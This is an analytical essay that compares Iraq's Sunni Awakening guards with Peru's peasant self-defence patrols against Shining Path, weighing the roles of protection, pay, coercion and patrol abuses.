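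The original article partly answers the critics. The decline was at least 1.9 times as fast after the guards formed as before, whichever interval from one to twelve months the researchers used. The thesis also requires only a faster decline, not the plunge the critics ask for. But they are right about Karkh, where the monthly fall went from 0.6 points to 1.7. That small change should count for less than a reversal from a steep rise to a steep fall, but a simple tally of areas treats them equally.

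The study's start dates for the guards may also be wrong. In another letter in the same exchange, Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar during the surge, point out that the military reported a successful "neighbourhood watch" in Muqdadiyah in March 2007. The study dates the guards there to February 2008. If officers recorded some groups only once the programme had a name, the study would count part of the guards' effect in the "before" period and understate it in those places.

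Other critics think the decline began too early for the surge to have caused it. In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, the Canadian defence scientists Minkov and Tikuisis (2017) looked again at the military's incident data and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. They trace the change in momentum to the autumn of 2006 and call the surge "an unnecessary gambit".

Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) makes a similar case from civilian deaths. Figures from Iraq Body Count, which tracks these deaths, show a peak average of 2,922 a month in the last quarter of 2006, falling to 2,480 in the second quarter of 2007 and 2,098 in the third. Attacks rose for a time, from about 1,815 a month in the first quarter of 2007 to 2,526 in the second, as the new troops arrived and launched offensives.

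An early peak weakens the claim that the surge started the decline, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the guards sped it up, because the steepest drop came late. Deaths fell by almost half between the third and fourth quarters of 2007, and guards had formed in 25 of the 38 areas by the end of the third. The Ramadi revolt began in the autumn of 2006, so it could also have contributed to the change in momentum.

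But in late August 2007, just before the steepest drop in deaths, the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia, the Mahdi Army, to cease fire. Hagan and colleagues think the ceasefire did more than the guards to reduce violence. Monthly deaths fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. In surveys, the share of Iraqis who thought security in their neighbourhood had improved over the previous six months rose from 24 percent in August to 46 percent the following March.

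Biddle and colleagues think the cease-fire resulted partly from the Sunni realignment. Once Sunni insurgents stopped attacking, Shia civilians had less need of a militia that was preying on them, and American troops were free to fight it. The timing would also fit a cease-fire unrelated to the realignment. By the study's count, the trend improved in 11 of the 13 areas where guards formed before June 2007. But the cease-fire cannot explain those improvements, because the three months after the guards formed had passed, or nearly passed, when Sadr announced it.

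Lindsay and Long argue that Anbar turned against AQI before the surge troops arrived, and that the troops later sent there spent most of their time on a largely fruitless search for remaining AQI fighters in remote areas. Biddle and colleagues accept that the Ramadi revolt came before the reinforcements, but argue that MacFarland was already using the methods that Petraeus later adopted across Iraq. So both sides agree that American support mattered in Ramadi, but disagree about whether the United States needed another 30,000 soldiers to provide it elsewhere.

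### Pay against protection

The best evidence that pay alone was not enough to cause the Awakening is still the four failed revolts, in which the tribes had also bargained for money. Musings on Iraq rejects much of the 2012 study's argument but calls the study's discussion of these revolts one of its strongest parts. It adds that the Americans had been offering Sunni groups money for years without much success.

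Pay could still have been necessary, because no area in the sample is known to have had protection without pay. The military began paying the Sons of Iraq from its emergency fund in June 2007, but the 13 early groups were already working by then, including one in central Ramadi in October 2006. This is some evidence against the view that the programme's money created the movement, but it does not show that these men fought unpaid. Some were drawing police wages, and others may have had money from elsewhere or expected it soon.

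SIGIR also gives one of the few figures for the danger of switching sides. In the spring of 2008, when attacks on the guards peaked, insurgents attacked them about 100 times a month and killed about 75 of them a month. There were nearly 100,000 guards, so each one's risk of being killed was below one in a thousand per month, or roughly 1 percent over a year. Earlier, AQI had killed almost half of the founders of the Anbar People's Council in about two months. This comparison exaggerates how much the danger fell, because leaders always ran more risk than men at checkpoints and SIGIR's count leaves out murdered relatives.

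Even so, a risk near 1 percent a year is far below the levels at which the household in the earlier example refused to turn. At that risk, a modest wage could attract many recruits, especially where other work was scarce. One former commander told the auditors that Shia insurgents in his area found it much harder to recruit once the Americans were paying salaries. Wages evidently also helped keep guards at their posts, since some left their checkpoints in Anbar and Kirkuk in June 2010 because the Iraqi government, which had taken over the payroll, was paying them late.

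People do not seem to have switched because the surge had beaten them. When guards formed, violence in the 38 areas averaged 97 percent of its level in the last four months of 2006, and in 15 of them it was higher than before the surge. Sunni insurgents could still inflict heavy losses on the Americans. Biddle and colleagues think the insurgents were at least as likely to have been worried about the Mahdi Army as about the surge. The Mahdi Army was taking Sunni neighbourhoods in Baghdad and, unlike the surge brigades, was not going to leave Iraq.

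Musings on Iraq agrees that Sunnis switched sides largely because they were losing to the Shia militias, and considers American money a poor explanation. It adds that the sectarian war affected Anbar even though few Shia lived there. Of 8,623 displaced families interviewed in the province in 2008, 77 percent had come from Baghdad, and they may have brought their fear of the militias with them. But incident counts don't measure what the sheikhs feared, and the study interviewed only coalition officers. The study acknowledges that settling the question would require systematic evidence of what Sunnis thought at the time.

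Many of the guards' leaders asked American commanders to keep the Iraqi army and police out of their areas, and the commanders often agreed. These requests are some evidence that the guards feared the Shia-led government as well as AQI, and saw the Americans as protection against both.

The number of soldiers nearby is a poor measure of that protection. Lindsay and Long point out that parts of two Marine battalions were in Hit when the Albu Nimr revolt failed in 2004, while one battalion was responsible for al-Qaim when the Albu Mahal turned on AQI. Before the surge, Anbar already had five times as many conventional troops per resident as Baghdad. They argue that the tribes needed only modest numbers of Americans, backed by armour, artillery, aircraft and intelligence. Their account of al-Qaim suggests that the tribesmen wanted this support to protect their smuggling trade and regain local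 power, which a $300 wage would not have given them.

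## Peru from 1982 to the mid-1990s, and who armed and paid the patrols

In Iraq one foreign army supplied the soldiers and most of the wages, usually within months of each other, but in Peru help reached the peasants piecemeal. Soldiers arrived in some districts years before the state handed out guns, drug traffickers paid for fighters in one valley, and several revolts began before any outsider had offered anything. These differences in timing and source make it easier to see what people needed before they would turn on Shining Path, and what they needed to survive afterwards.

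The fullest account is the truth commission's chapter *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*. The commission's researchers interviewed patrol commanders and people the patrols had harmed, and concluded that the line between hero and villain was thinner in the patrols than in any other group.

### How Shining Path won villages and lost them

In 1980 Shining Path raided small estates in Ayacucho, occupied land and harvested the owners' crops. The owners fled, and the police abandoned their rural posts. Most peasants were glad to see both go, according to Carlos Tapia's *La autodefensa armada del campesinado* (1995). Tapia had surveyed some 40 estates near Vinchos in 1967. On one, tenants owed the owner more than a hundred days of unpaid work a year, and their wives and eldest daughters had to serve in his house.

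The land reform of 1969 ended most of this, so Tapia argues that Shining Path came to free peasants from a system that had already collapsed. It had no remedy for their poverty, so it relied increasingly on force, which would explain why its support was shallow. Some villages still stayed with it for years, partly, he adds, because villages under its control shared the livestock it took from those that resisted, until there was little left to take.

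His best evidence is the story of Chupacc, a highland community four hours from the police post at Vinchos. One Saturday in June 1982, fifteen strangers, some of them armed, interrupted a football match and lectured the village for three hours. A local university student, the son of one of the better-off families, was with them. The village's municipal agent agreed to their plans, and the others went along.

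At first Shining Path handed out flour, noodles and rice from lorries it had robbed. Peasants came to the handouts but increasingly skipped the political meetings. The group banned sales in the towns, and its commissar of justice shaved people's heads for minor offences and gave 40 to 50 lashes for serious ones. In 1983 the commanders declared a state of siege, and nobody could enter or leave the village without permission. By then the village's own fighters were bringing home their dead and wounded but no food. Early in 1984 the commanders cut the throats of five villagers during an assembly, suspecting them of planning a revolt. They then ordered every family to halve its sowing so that nobody would have anything to trade. Villagers smuggled notes to other communities in sacks of quinoa.

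Tapia heard this from one man, who was leading a campaign to resettle the village and asked to remain anonymous. But the commission describes a similar sequence in nearby Vinchos, where people first became discontented when the party stopped them from travelling. It also identifies a cause within the party. As Shining Path extended the war to other regions, it moved away its first, politically trained commanders. Untrained local youths replaced them and used the party's power in their own family quarrels and village feuds. Soon they were murdering communal authorities and better-off peasants.

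The siege and killings at Chupacc followed the army's entry into the war in December 1982, which fits Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to lose his territory takes more from it. The ban on trade needs a different explanation, because Shining Path meant it to starve the cities. Its organisers were defending that plan in the Apurímac valley in 1982, when they had little to fear from the army.

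### The revolts of early 1983

The best-known early revolts took place in the high country above the town of Huanta. In January 1983 villagers at Huaychao killed seven Shining Path insurgents, and villagers at Uchuraccay killed five, because the group had murdered their communal authorities. In February the people of Sacsamarca, further south, got the local Shining Path commanders drunk and killed them with knives and stones.

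The three revolts were local and uncoordinated, and most peasants in Ayacucho were still trying to stay out of the war. Shining Path took revenge in the massacre at Lucanamarca and also killed more than a hundred people from Uchuraccay. Degregori, Coronel and colleagues (1996), in *Las rondas campesinas y la derrota de Sendero Luminoso*, describe how survivors of Uchuraccay returned from the towns and the jungle on 10 October 1993. About seventy people reached the abandoned village, where some met relatives they had believed dead.

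By then marines had arrived in Huanta. They gathered scattered families into fortified villages and made them form civil defence committees, on the model of the American "strategic hamlets" in Vietnam. The historian Lewis Taylor, whom the commission quotes, thinks the marines also repeated the Americans' mistakes. They paid little attention to old disputes between communities, interrupted farming, and protected the committees so poorly that Shining Path's organisers could work inside the villages.

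Ccarhuahurán already had self-defence groups when the marines came in August 1983. The marines left 36 men there, and 600 families from eight settlements moved in by choice. In the same district, seven neighbouring communities gathered at Chaca without a garrison. Chaca held out against several Shining Path attacks, which suggests that people living close together could provide some of their own protection. The garrison at Ccarhuahurán also affected how the patrols behaved. Men from Ccarhuahurán raided neighbouring communities alongside the soldiers, more to loot than to look for insurgents, while Chaca's patrols mostly guarded their own village. The commission's researchers noticed the same difference in other parts of Ayacucho and in Junín, the department to the north.

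### Vinchos from 1984

In Vinchos many of the men who planned the revolt had sympathised with Shining Path or worked for it. Leaders from different villages met in secret and fought at first with hand weapons and a few home-made guns. The district's patrol president, identified by the pseudonym "Juan Pardo", told a workshop in 1991 that the insurgents were all around them and that the villagers rose from one day to the next, without knowing how to defend themselves. Tapia quotes him dating the first patrols to 1980–82, but the commission's date of 1984 is more plausible, because Pardo also remembers help from patrols that did not exist until then.

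The army took an interest after the revolt had begun. In August 1984 General Adrián Huamán, who commanded the Ayacucho emergency zone, spoke to 8,000 peasants in the square at Vinchos. He gave them the right to defend themselves "with the weapons they have in their hands", which were mostly their own.

An anonymous Shining Path militant, apparently a teacher, described the patrols' effect in a notebook in 1985. He wrote that they had destroyed dozens of the party's village committees and hundreds of its supporters, and that 90 percent of its fighters had deserted or been captured. Some local platoons had handed over their commanders and joined the patrols. He had no reason to flatter the peasants, but he may have exaggerated their strength to excuse the party's losses, and nobody knows how he arrived at 90 percent.

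Chupacc, a few hours away, fared much worse. The army came in May 1984 and demanded names. One villager gave them, and the soldiers killed the people he had named. Over the following nights, Shining Path's remaining supporters killed those they suspected of helping the army. In October 1989 the insurgents returned and killed 26 people. The village had only one shotgun in April 1990, when the insurgents attacked again with hundreds of peasants from other communities and killed 14.

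In February 1991 the army finally gave Chupacc 20 shotguns, but these could not make up for the lack of a garrison or a network of armed neighbours. Eight patrol members died in a raid that May. On 2 November a larger force scattered the patrol, killed 37 villagers, most of them women, old people and children, and burned every house. In 1994 returning families found 68 people there, down from about 1,300 in 1981.

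### The Apurímac valley

Settlers in the Apurímac valley founded a farmers' federation in 1979. It had about a hundred local branches, and in 1982 it began trading cube, a root used in insecticides, to break the big merchants' monopoly. Shining Path's first organisers, no more than ten people aged between 16 and 25, arrived that year. Ponciano del Pino, in his chapter of the book by Degregori and colleagues, describes a meeting where they explained the plan to starve the cities. A peasant asked what would happen to the fruit, coffee and cacao, which would rot. After a pause, the organisers replied that the party would decide.

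In October 1982 Shining Path looted the warehouse of the main cube dealer in Santa Rosa. The merchants blamed the farmers' federation and had its leaders jailed. In August 1983 the marines seized its main leader, Julio Orozco Huamaní, who never returned. By the end of that year the federation had stopped working. The settlers had lost the organisation best able to coordinate a revolt against Shining Path, partly because of the actions of the state, which later wanted such a revolt.

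The revolt instead began to the south, in Anchihuay and Chikintirca, on the edge of the highlands. In December 1982 Shining Path killed three communal authorities there who had refused to collaborate or step aside. When its fighters withdrew before the army's advance, the Chikintirca assembly decided to defend the community against these strangers before the strangers exterminated it. The first bands included many evangelical Protestants and carried axes, machetes and a few old hunting guns. This sequence partly fits Kalyvas's theory, because the villagers organised only once Shining Path's hold had loosened. However, they did so before any other force was protecting them.

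Early in 1984 an army officer came south to organise them. Del Pino calls him Major Rick, while the commission calls him Vic and is unsure whether he was a major or a captain. He led a march down into the valley, and hundreds of peasants joined on the way. In April or May they reached Pichiwillca, a small settlement whose people were ready to join them. On 21 June 1984 the patrols founded a valley-wide federation there, the Defensa Civil Antisubversiva (DECAS). Antonio Cárdenas, then 19, became its undisputed leader. By mid-1985 the DECAS and the armed forces controlled the valley.

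In August 1985 soldiers massacred peasants at Accomarca, elsewhere in Ayacucho, and Alan García, the new president, dismissed several senior generals. The armed forces responded by ceasing to fight and staying in their barracks. By 1987 Shining Path had retaken much of the valley. Patrol members told del Pino that Shining Path had killed people almost at the barracks gates, and that some officers took presents and money to leave it alone. In June 1987 its gunmen fired on a convoy of boats from the riverbank and killed 11 men of the DECAS. The patrols refused to have anything more to do with the soldiers and sometimes fought them.

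When the soldiers withdrew, the patrols lost most of what they had gained, as one would expect if outside protection matters. But the patrols around Pichiwillca and Anchihuay lasted about three years with little outside help, longer than any of the failed movements in Anbar. They had better guns than most highland villages, thanks to money from the drug trade, and they could call on one another for help.

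In 1988 Shining Path decided that its war had reached "strategic equilibrium", a stage for which it needed many more peasants, and it put much more pressure on the villages. On 13 April about 40 well-armed fighters and hundreds of local peasants attacked Pichiwillca. Hours earlier the patrols at nearby Palmapampa had refused to receive a passing detachment of marines because, they told del Pino, the marines "were like our enemies". When Anchihuay's men rushed to help Pichiwillca, the marines joined them, and together they drove off the attackers and killed more than ten. Tapia dates these events to March and writes that the DECAS found out about the plan and struck first. After the battle, dozens of settlements organised patrols, and within two years the DECAS had regained the valley.

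The DECAS, itself a federation of peasants, also began to protect peasants elsewhere. Authorities in the highlands of La Mar province asked for help, and on 9 August 1989 about 200 men set out from Santa Rosa for the town of Tambo to reorganise the patrols there. The DECAS then kept a unit of full-time fighters at Tambo for a year and paid for its upkeep.

The protection was never complete. *From Victims to Heroes* (Fumerton, 2002) describes a refugee called Daniel who lived beside Tambo's army post. Government soldiers had sacked his home village, and Shining Path had burned the house he later built in the jungle. Even beside the post, he watched for insurgents at night.

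### Tulumayo, 1989–90

The people of the Tulumayo valley put up with Shining Path for two years while it allowed them to trade with the larger Mantaro valley. Late in 1989 its commanders blocked the road, forbade villagers to take potatoes to market and let them sow only enough to feed themselves and the party's columns. Hunger spread. Elmer Orihuela, a patrol leader there who later became a mayor, called the roadblock Shining Path's mistake. The abuse explanation fits Tulumayo best of the three areas, because villagers who had tolerated Shining Path's rule revolted within weeks of a specific new demand.

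*Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* gives the order of events. In mid-December 1989 some villagers met at Talhuis to plan a defence, and Shining Path found and killed them. Others took their place and in early January 1990 sent a delegation to the army base at Concepción, but the army distrusted them and refused to help. The villagers still organised, using the system of lookouts that Shining Path had taught them, and some of Shining Path's local commanders joined them. A few days later the villagers fought one of Shining Path's main columns and lost eight men.

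In March they ambushed another column near Cochas and killed nine insurgents. They cut off the dead men's heads and took them to the barracks at Huancayo to prove which side they were on. The army began to trust them and soon drew up the patrol schedule with them. Within three months all 48 communities in the valley had patrols, and Shining Path left for good.

Tulumayo is also the hardest of the three areas for Kalyvas's theory to explain. There had been no police in the valley since 1987, Shining Path ran the villages, and the army turned the rebels away. But the rebels were unprotected for only about two months before the army began supporting them, and they knew Shining Path's methods from the inside. The case shows that people can start a revolt without a protector, but not how long these rebels could have kept theirs going.

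### Who paid for the patrols

Local commanders, especially in the navy, supplied peasants with some weapons on their own authority long before the law allowed it. According to Tapia, the army also secretly gave selected men grenades and a few military weapons, and taught them to make their own guns.

The Apurímac patrols got more money from a levy on drug traffickers, which they also used to pay their full-time fighters. The arrangement suited both sides, because Shining Path wanted a subsistence economy and the traffickers needed farmers who sold coca. But in the Huallaga valley, further north, traffickers later allied with Shining Path, and in parts of the Apurímac its organisers told farmers that the drug trade was open to all. Patrolling also pushed farmers towards coca. Del Pino found that guard duty and searches left them little time for their fields, and coca needed less work than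 other crops.

The money helps explain how the DECAS endured while the army stayed in its barracks, but not how the revolt began, since the first bands in the south of the valley fought with axes and machetes. The commission found no sign that most patrol leaders had grown rich. The exception was the most famous, a former rural teacher with the nom de guerre Huayhuaco, who went to prison for drug trafficking.

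In March 1989 Huayhuaco told the newspaper Expreso that with a hundred army rifles he would bring peace to Ayacucho by the end of the year. Mario Vargas Llosa, the novelist and presidential candidate, wanted the state to arm the patrols, but General Howard Rodríguez, who commanded the emergency zone, warned that this would create a parallel army. García then flew to Rinconada, Huayhuaco's home, and handed over about a hundred shotguns. The commission gives no date and considers the gift symbolic. Del Pino dates it to December 1989 and says the weapons were rifles.

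In 1990 the DECAS created special units of men aged 18 to 35 so that everyone else could go back to farming. From 1991 the residents of each zone paid these fighters themselves. In 1993 a member earned 180 soles a month in the town of San Francisco and 280 in Palmapampa. By 1994, according to Tapia, every household in San Francisco owed 15 soles a month and a fighter received about 350, so it took about 23 households to pay one fighter.

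When the danger passed that year, lorry owners hired some of the unemployed fighters to guard the road to Tambo for about 500 soles a month each. They raised the money by charging 10 soles per lorry. At about 20 lorries a day, that would have paid for a dozen men.

### Laws, shotguns and committees

In November 1991, Legislative Decree 740 allowed the state to give the patrols weapons, and Decree 741 recognised them as self-defence committees under the local military command. Days earlier, Congress had passed a bill that let patrols carry arms but put them under local civilian authorities. President Fujimori objected that patrols outside military control could set off an uncontrollable explosion, and that mayors in charge of them would become targets. His opponents replied that mayors and councillors were already the main targets. The argument ended in April 1992, when Fujimori staged a coup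 against Congress.

The state began giving out some shotguns in early 1991, and the numbers grew quickly after the decrees. The next table combines the anthropologist Orin Starn's estimates for 1990 with army figures for December 1994, both as Tapia reports them.

| Area | Committees, 1990 | Committees, 1994 | Members, 1994 | Shotguns from the state, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayacucho | 300 | 1,560 | Over 60,000 | Over 6,000 |
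| Junín | 350 | 525 | 35,000 | 3,800 |
| Whole country | 1,020, in five departments | About 4,200 | About 240,000 | 16,000 |

About a thousand committees therefore existed before the state recognised any of them. Tapia thinks many of the later ones formed because Shining Path was already losing, which made organising seem less risky to communities that had refused to do so. Some of the later committees were probably existing rondas from the north. In January 1993 the armed forces gave the unarmed northern rondas 30 days to adopt the new rules, and between a fifth and a quarter did so. Starn had counted northern rondas in about 3,500 villages, so those that adopted the rules could account for 700 to 900 of the 4,200 committees.

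The armed forces later told the commission that there were about 8,000 committees with 500,000 members. The commission distrusted this count, partly because it included many northern rondas and partly because it implied that the total had doubled while Shining Path was in retreat. The Defence Ministry's count of 15,179 weapons is close to the army's earlier figure, but it leaves out the weapons the patrols had bought for themselves.

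The state provided 16,000 shotguns for 240,000 patrol members, or one for every fifteen people. Having guns did not guarantee a defence. When delegates at a congress of patrol leaders in Ayacucho asked for more guns in September 1994, an army officer replied by citing the massacre at Huayllao, where 18 of the 20 men on guard had gone to the fair at Tambo and the other two were drunk. He was there to refuse their requests, so he had reason to choose cases that blamed the patrols.

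This arrangement had little in common with the Iraqi payroll, under which the Americans budgeted about $300 a month for each guard. There is no record of the Peruvian state paying ordinary patrol members a regular wage, and the delegates in 1994 were still asking for an allowance for men who spent a week or two away on patrol. If each of the Apurímac's fifteen zones supported 20 to 30 special fighters, the valley had 300 to 450 paid men among roughly 20,000 with guns.

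Compensation for the dead and wounded was also meagre. It covered only people killed or wounded from 1992 onwards, after the worst of the fighting, and by the end of 2002 the state had approved 44 of 90 claims. In Tulumayo the patrols nonetheless continued until 1998, four years after the soldiers left and the army ordered the patrols to stop. Money cannot explain why tens of thousands of people stood guard, though it can explain why a few hundred young men in the Apurímac fought full-time.

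### Forced recruitment and killings by the patrols

Many of those others had no choice, although Decree 741 describes the committees as having arisen "freely and spontaneously". Communities that refused the marines' order to organise risked being accused of siding with Shining Path, and by the commission's account the patrols treated refusal in much the same way. The DECAS sent letters giving neighbouring settlements fifteen days to form a patrol and threatening harsh reprisals if they did not. Witnesses told the commission that the DECAS also carried out massacres to impose patrols. Cárdenas denied this but admitted to "small excesses" by some commanders. In Vinchos, patrols were forcing neighbouring villages to join before the army arrived, and some people died for resisting. The Tulumayo committee sent every village an ultimatum.

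The speed with which the patrols spread is poor evidence of how many people had turned against Shining Path, because if armed neighbours threaten anyone who stays out, a village may join without wanting to fight at all. This applies even to the 48 communities that organised within three months, which resemble the rush in Granovetter's threshold model. Degregori and colleagues do not think coercion explains everything. Del Pino argues that every committee that functioned depended partly on the peasants' own will, however brutally it had begun, and the commission points out that the marines' harsher methods of 1983–84 had failed to produce committees that worked.

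Some patrols used the war to rob or punish their neighbours. Masked men in Vinchos claimed they had come to organise a community, then took its cattle. The patrol of Acos Vinchos raided the settlements of neighbouring Quinua until Quinua formed a patrol to defend itself. Quinua's leaders were themselves accused of 26 murders. In 1991 patrols from Tulumayo abducted seven or eight people in the jungle, and nobody saw them again. In September 1993 a patrol of Asháninka, an indigenous people of the central jungle, killed ten settlers near Pichanaki who had refused to form a patrol.

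Life inside the fortified villages was harsh too. In some, falling asleep on guard brought a heavier punishment than rape. The patrols made widows and single women take part, and some women fought with slings and stones. On joint patrols, soldiers often made the peasants walk in front. A man from the village of Paqcha said the peasants had served as the soldiers' shield, but a patrol member in Satipo insisted they led because they knew the ground.

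The commission gives no total for how many people the patrols killed, and it believes that many patrols, perhaps most, never operated outside their own community and quietly dissolved after the war. Its list of abuses relies heavily on testimony, and people in the Apurímac valley were still reluctant to talk. Even so, the recorded abuses were too widespread for the patrols to be described simply as villagers freeing themselves. For some villagers, the patrols were another armed group that took cattle and killed people who disobeyed.

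Many patrol commanders were in prison in Ayacucho in the early 1990s, but most were out within months, with help from the army's lawyers, a congressman and the local bishop. An amnesty law freed others. The patrols of Ocros, under a commander known as Lagarto, had attacked neighbouring communities with the army's protection. Lagarto won another term as the district's mayor in the municipal elections of November 2002.

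## Why some Peruvian communities rose and others did not

By the end of 1989 nearly every community in northern Ayacucho had a patrol. In the department's centre-south provinces of Cangallo, Víctor Fajardo and Vilcashuamán, most communities did not form patrols until the army pressed them to in the 1990s. The people of both areas were mostly Quechua-speaking peasants neglected by the same government, and Shining Path killed people in both.

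The usual explanation of the patrols does not account for why Huanta organised years before Cangallo. *The Recognition of Indigenous Peruvian Communities and Declining Violence*, a summary from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that Shining Path's growing violence and authoritarian rule alienated many indigenous communities, which formed committees in response. Shining Path had some goodwill to lose, since some insurgents had learned Quechua and married into indigenous families. The summary adds that nearly 75 percent of the estimated 70,000 people killed in the war were indigenous, although indigenous people made up only 26 percent of the population. But soldiers and patrols killed some of them, and the total cannot explain the difference in timing.

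### The north and the centre-south

Some people in the south were willing to fight. Sacsamarca, which killed its Shining Path commanders in February 1983, borders the provinces that held back, and so does Lucanamarca, where Shining Path took its revenge. Neighbouring communities had seen what happened to people who rose without protection, which may be one reason they waited.

Another possible reason is that Shining Path had a firmer hold there. It began its war in May 1980 by burning ballot boxes at Chuschi, in Cangallo. In *Las milicias de Ayacucho como agentes de reconstrucción y transformación social* (2024), Mario Fumerton, who did fieldwork in Ayacucho between 1997 and 2009, compares the department's patrols with village uprisings against the Taliban in Afghanistan. He argues that in both places, heavy violence against civilians led to spontaneous patrols only where people were willing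 to accept the risk and the insurgents did not yet have complete control, because a village needs some room to organise.

The first condition, willingness to take the risk, adds little, since anyone who rose evidently had it. The second, incomplete control, is more useful because an observer could check it before a revolt. It fits the first bands in the south of the Apurímac valley, which formed as Shining Path withdrew, but it fits the Tulumayo valley badly, because Shining Path ran the villages there when people rose. Incomplete control was probably helpful for starting a revolt, but not necessary.

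Fumerton also finds that communities with a history of defending themselves against outside threats were mostly the first to organise on their own. A proper test would rank communities by their earlier experience, including those that stayed quiet. Otherwise it is too easy to find a history of fighting in any village that later fought, especially in a region with many old boundary disputes.

The marines imposed committees in Huanta from 1983, but the centre-south did not come under comparable military pressure until the 1990s. Some of the fivefold growth in Ayacucho's committees between 1990 and 1994 therefore reflects a change in what the army demanded rather than a collapse in sympathy for Shining Path.

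### Imposed or voluntary

Fumerton (2001), in *Rondas Campesinas in the Peruvian Civil War*, argues that the patrols were principally a response to Shining Path's coercion of the peasants who had once supported it. He says the security forces did not merely impose them, since the peasants' own initiative was at least as important at certain stages. Some people see the patrols as an army creation because the army pushed so hard for them. Fumerton has argued against that view for more than twenty years, although his emphasis has varied.

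In *Beyond Counterinsurgency*, Fumerton (2018) gives the armed forces a larger role. He dates the first breaks between peasants and Shining Path to the second half of 1982. The party's killing of local authorities caused great resentment, particularly among the victims' relatives, and some communities formed self-defence groups, but these were isolated. Patrols spread widely between 1983 and 1985, and he calls the armed forces the "principal catalyst" in that period.

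The two articles are compatible if abuse explains how the earliest patrols began and military pressure explains much of how they spread. If so, the number of patrols in early 1983 is some evidence of how peasants felt towards Shining Path, but the number in 1985 reflects where soldiers had been at least as much as it reflects peasants' feelings.

Fumerton also thinks that a patrol's origin affected how it behaved afterwards. He says communities in the uplands of Huanta and the districts of Vinchos, Ocros and Concepción formed patrols on their own initiative. They often made formal mutual defence pacts, which lowered the risk of violence between neighbours. Some communities that soldiers forced to form patrols had long-standing land disputes and used the patrols to attack each other.

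This distinction is not clear-cut, because the patrols of Vinchos and Ocros, two of his four examples, coerced or attacked their neighbours. Pacts may have restrained the communities that signed them and had no effect on the others. Either way, a researcher can't infer from a patrol's conduct whether its members had volunteered.

Compared with other countries, Peru falls somewhere in the middle in how far the state forced communities to form militias. In Guatemala the military forced communities into the great majority of civil patrols. Fumerton finds little evidence that the Afghan government or NATO forces coerced villages into forming the Afghan Local Police, and he thinks it unlikely that Uganda's government forced people in the Teso region to create their militia, the Arrow Group. He argues that state support was crucial to keeping the militias going in all four countries, whoever had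 started them. He also credits Peru's rural patrols, more than its armed forces, with defeating Shining Path. Both claims can be true, but together they mean that the patrols he considers decisive depended on the state.

Recent Peruvian research pays more attention to differences among the peasants. *Los Comités de Autodefensa y participación indígena en Huamanga*, a thesis about the province that surrounds the departmental capital, distinguishes between peasants from former estates and those who lived in communities. The former estate peasants submitted to the state's orders, while the communities used various strategies with both the army and Shining Path. If this holds more widely, one village could obey an officer's demand while the next bargained over the same demand, for reasons that predate the war.

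Some committee members told the thesis's researchers that the army had coerced them, and very few had volunteered for commando training in the barracks of Lima and Ayacucho. The small number of volunteers is weaker evidence of imposed patrols than it seems, because a man might willingly guard his own village but refuse to leave it, as the Desert Protectors did in Iraq when the coalition wanted to send them elsewhere. But the thesis describes heavy suffering among those who served, including forced migration, broken families and, in some cases, a solitary life after the war.

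Malthaner's *Civilian agency in civil war* compares three Peruvian villages whose ties to armed groups ranged from voluntary alliance through enforced collaboration to autonomy. Given that variety, it makes little sense to ask whether the patrols as a whole were imposed. The answer could also change over time within one village. Men whom soldiers had forced to patrol in 1984 might have had their own reasons to continue in 1989, after Shining Path had killed some of their fellow patrollers.

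### How the army's violence could help the army

Soldiers also killed large numbers of peasants, which ought to have driven the survivors towards Shining Path. *State Violence and Wartime Civilian Agency* (Schubiger, 2021) uses evidence from Peru to study how such violence affects what civilians do. The title of a paper Schubiger gave in 2014 linked state violence with "counterinsurgent collective action", which means people organising together against the insurgents. State violence could lead to such organising in at least three ways.

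The most direct reason to form a patrol was that it could protect a village from the army. Fumerton describes soldiers who distrusted everyone because the insurgents hid among civilians, and who took any reluctance to form a patrol as support for Shining Path. Once a village had fought the insurgents, the army could treat it as loyal. The Tulumayo rebels took severed heads to the barracks to win this trust.

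The decision rule from the earlier section can include this danger. Let s be the extra risk that soldiers kill a member of a household because its village has no patrol. The household then turns on the insurgents when

q < d + s + (T + w)/L.

With the earlier invented numbers and no danger from the army, the household accepted a risk of reprisal, q, of up to 0.20. If the danger from the army, s, is 0.25, it accepts up to 0.45, even though Shining Path is no crueller. With s still at 0.25, the household would turn at any risk below 0.25 even if Shining Path took nothing and never harmed obedient people, and nobody paid the household for turning. A patrol can therefore exist without any predation by the group it fights.

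This works only if the soldiers treat villages with patrols better. If they kill people just as readily after a village has organised, s is zero and their violence gives nobody a reason to join. The army's violence in 1983 was largely indiscriminate, but patrol membership may have been one of the few signs of loyalty its officers recognised.

The soldiers' campaign also emptied large parts of the countryside, and thousands of refugees had to resettle in concentrated settlements. Living close together had helped the villagers of Chaca hold out without a garrison. In the threshold model, resettlement could bring together enough people to defend themselves even if no individual had become more willing to fight. It would also put them within reach of an officer who was setting up committees.

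The third way involves old quarrels. Fumerton writes that peasants denounced neighbours and even relatives to one armed side or the other over land, inheritance or envy. Once a village had a patrol and an officer's trust, it could denounce a rival that had neither. The rival then needed a patrol too, whatever it thought of Shining Path. Patrols could spread from village to village this way, which from a distance looks like growing anger at the insurgents.

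State violence did not always have this effect. In 1985 soldiers massacred villagers at Accomarca, in Vilcashuamán, one of the provinces that held back from forming patrols. The armed forces then withdrew to their barracks, so the survivors had no officer demanding a patrol or garrison to support one. Killings by soldiers seem likely to lead to patrols where the soldiers stay and offer safety in return for organising. Elsewhere, the killings may only leave people more frightened and less able to act together.

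### Village stories and village institutions

Fear of either side doesn't fully explain why communities in similar danger behaved differently. When Shining Path moved into the jungle around the Ene valley, many communities gave in to its demands and many did not. Kalyvas uses the Ene as an example of people following whoever is in control. Zech's political science dissertation at the University of Washington, *Between Two Fires* (2016), uses the same area to show how much communities' responses varied. A Franciscan priest, Mariano Gagnon, helped lead one Asháninka community against Shining Path with small arms, spears and bows. Other missionaries and villagers gave aid to those in need and pushed for peace.

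Zech argues that communities are more likely to turn to violence when the stories they tell about their situation and their enemies make it legitimate. In this account, whether people then act together depends on the community's institutions. A village that can call on its members and keep them involved may produce a lasting patrol. Otherwise, there may be only isolated, disorganised acts.

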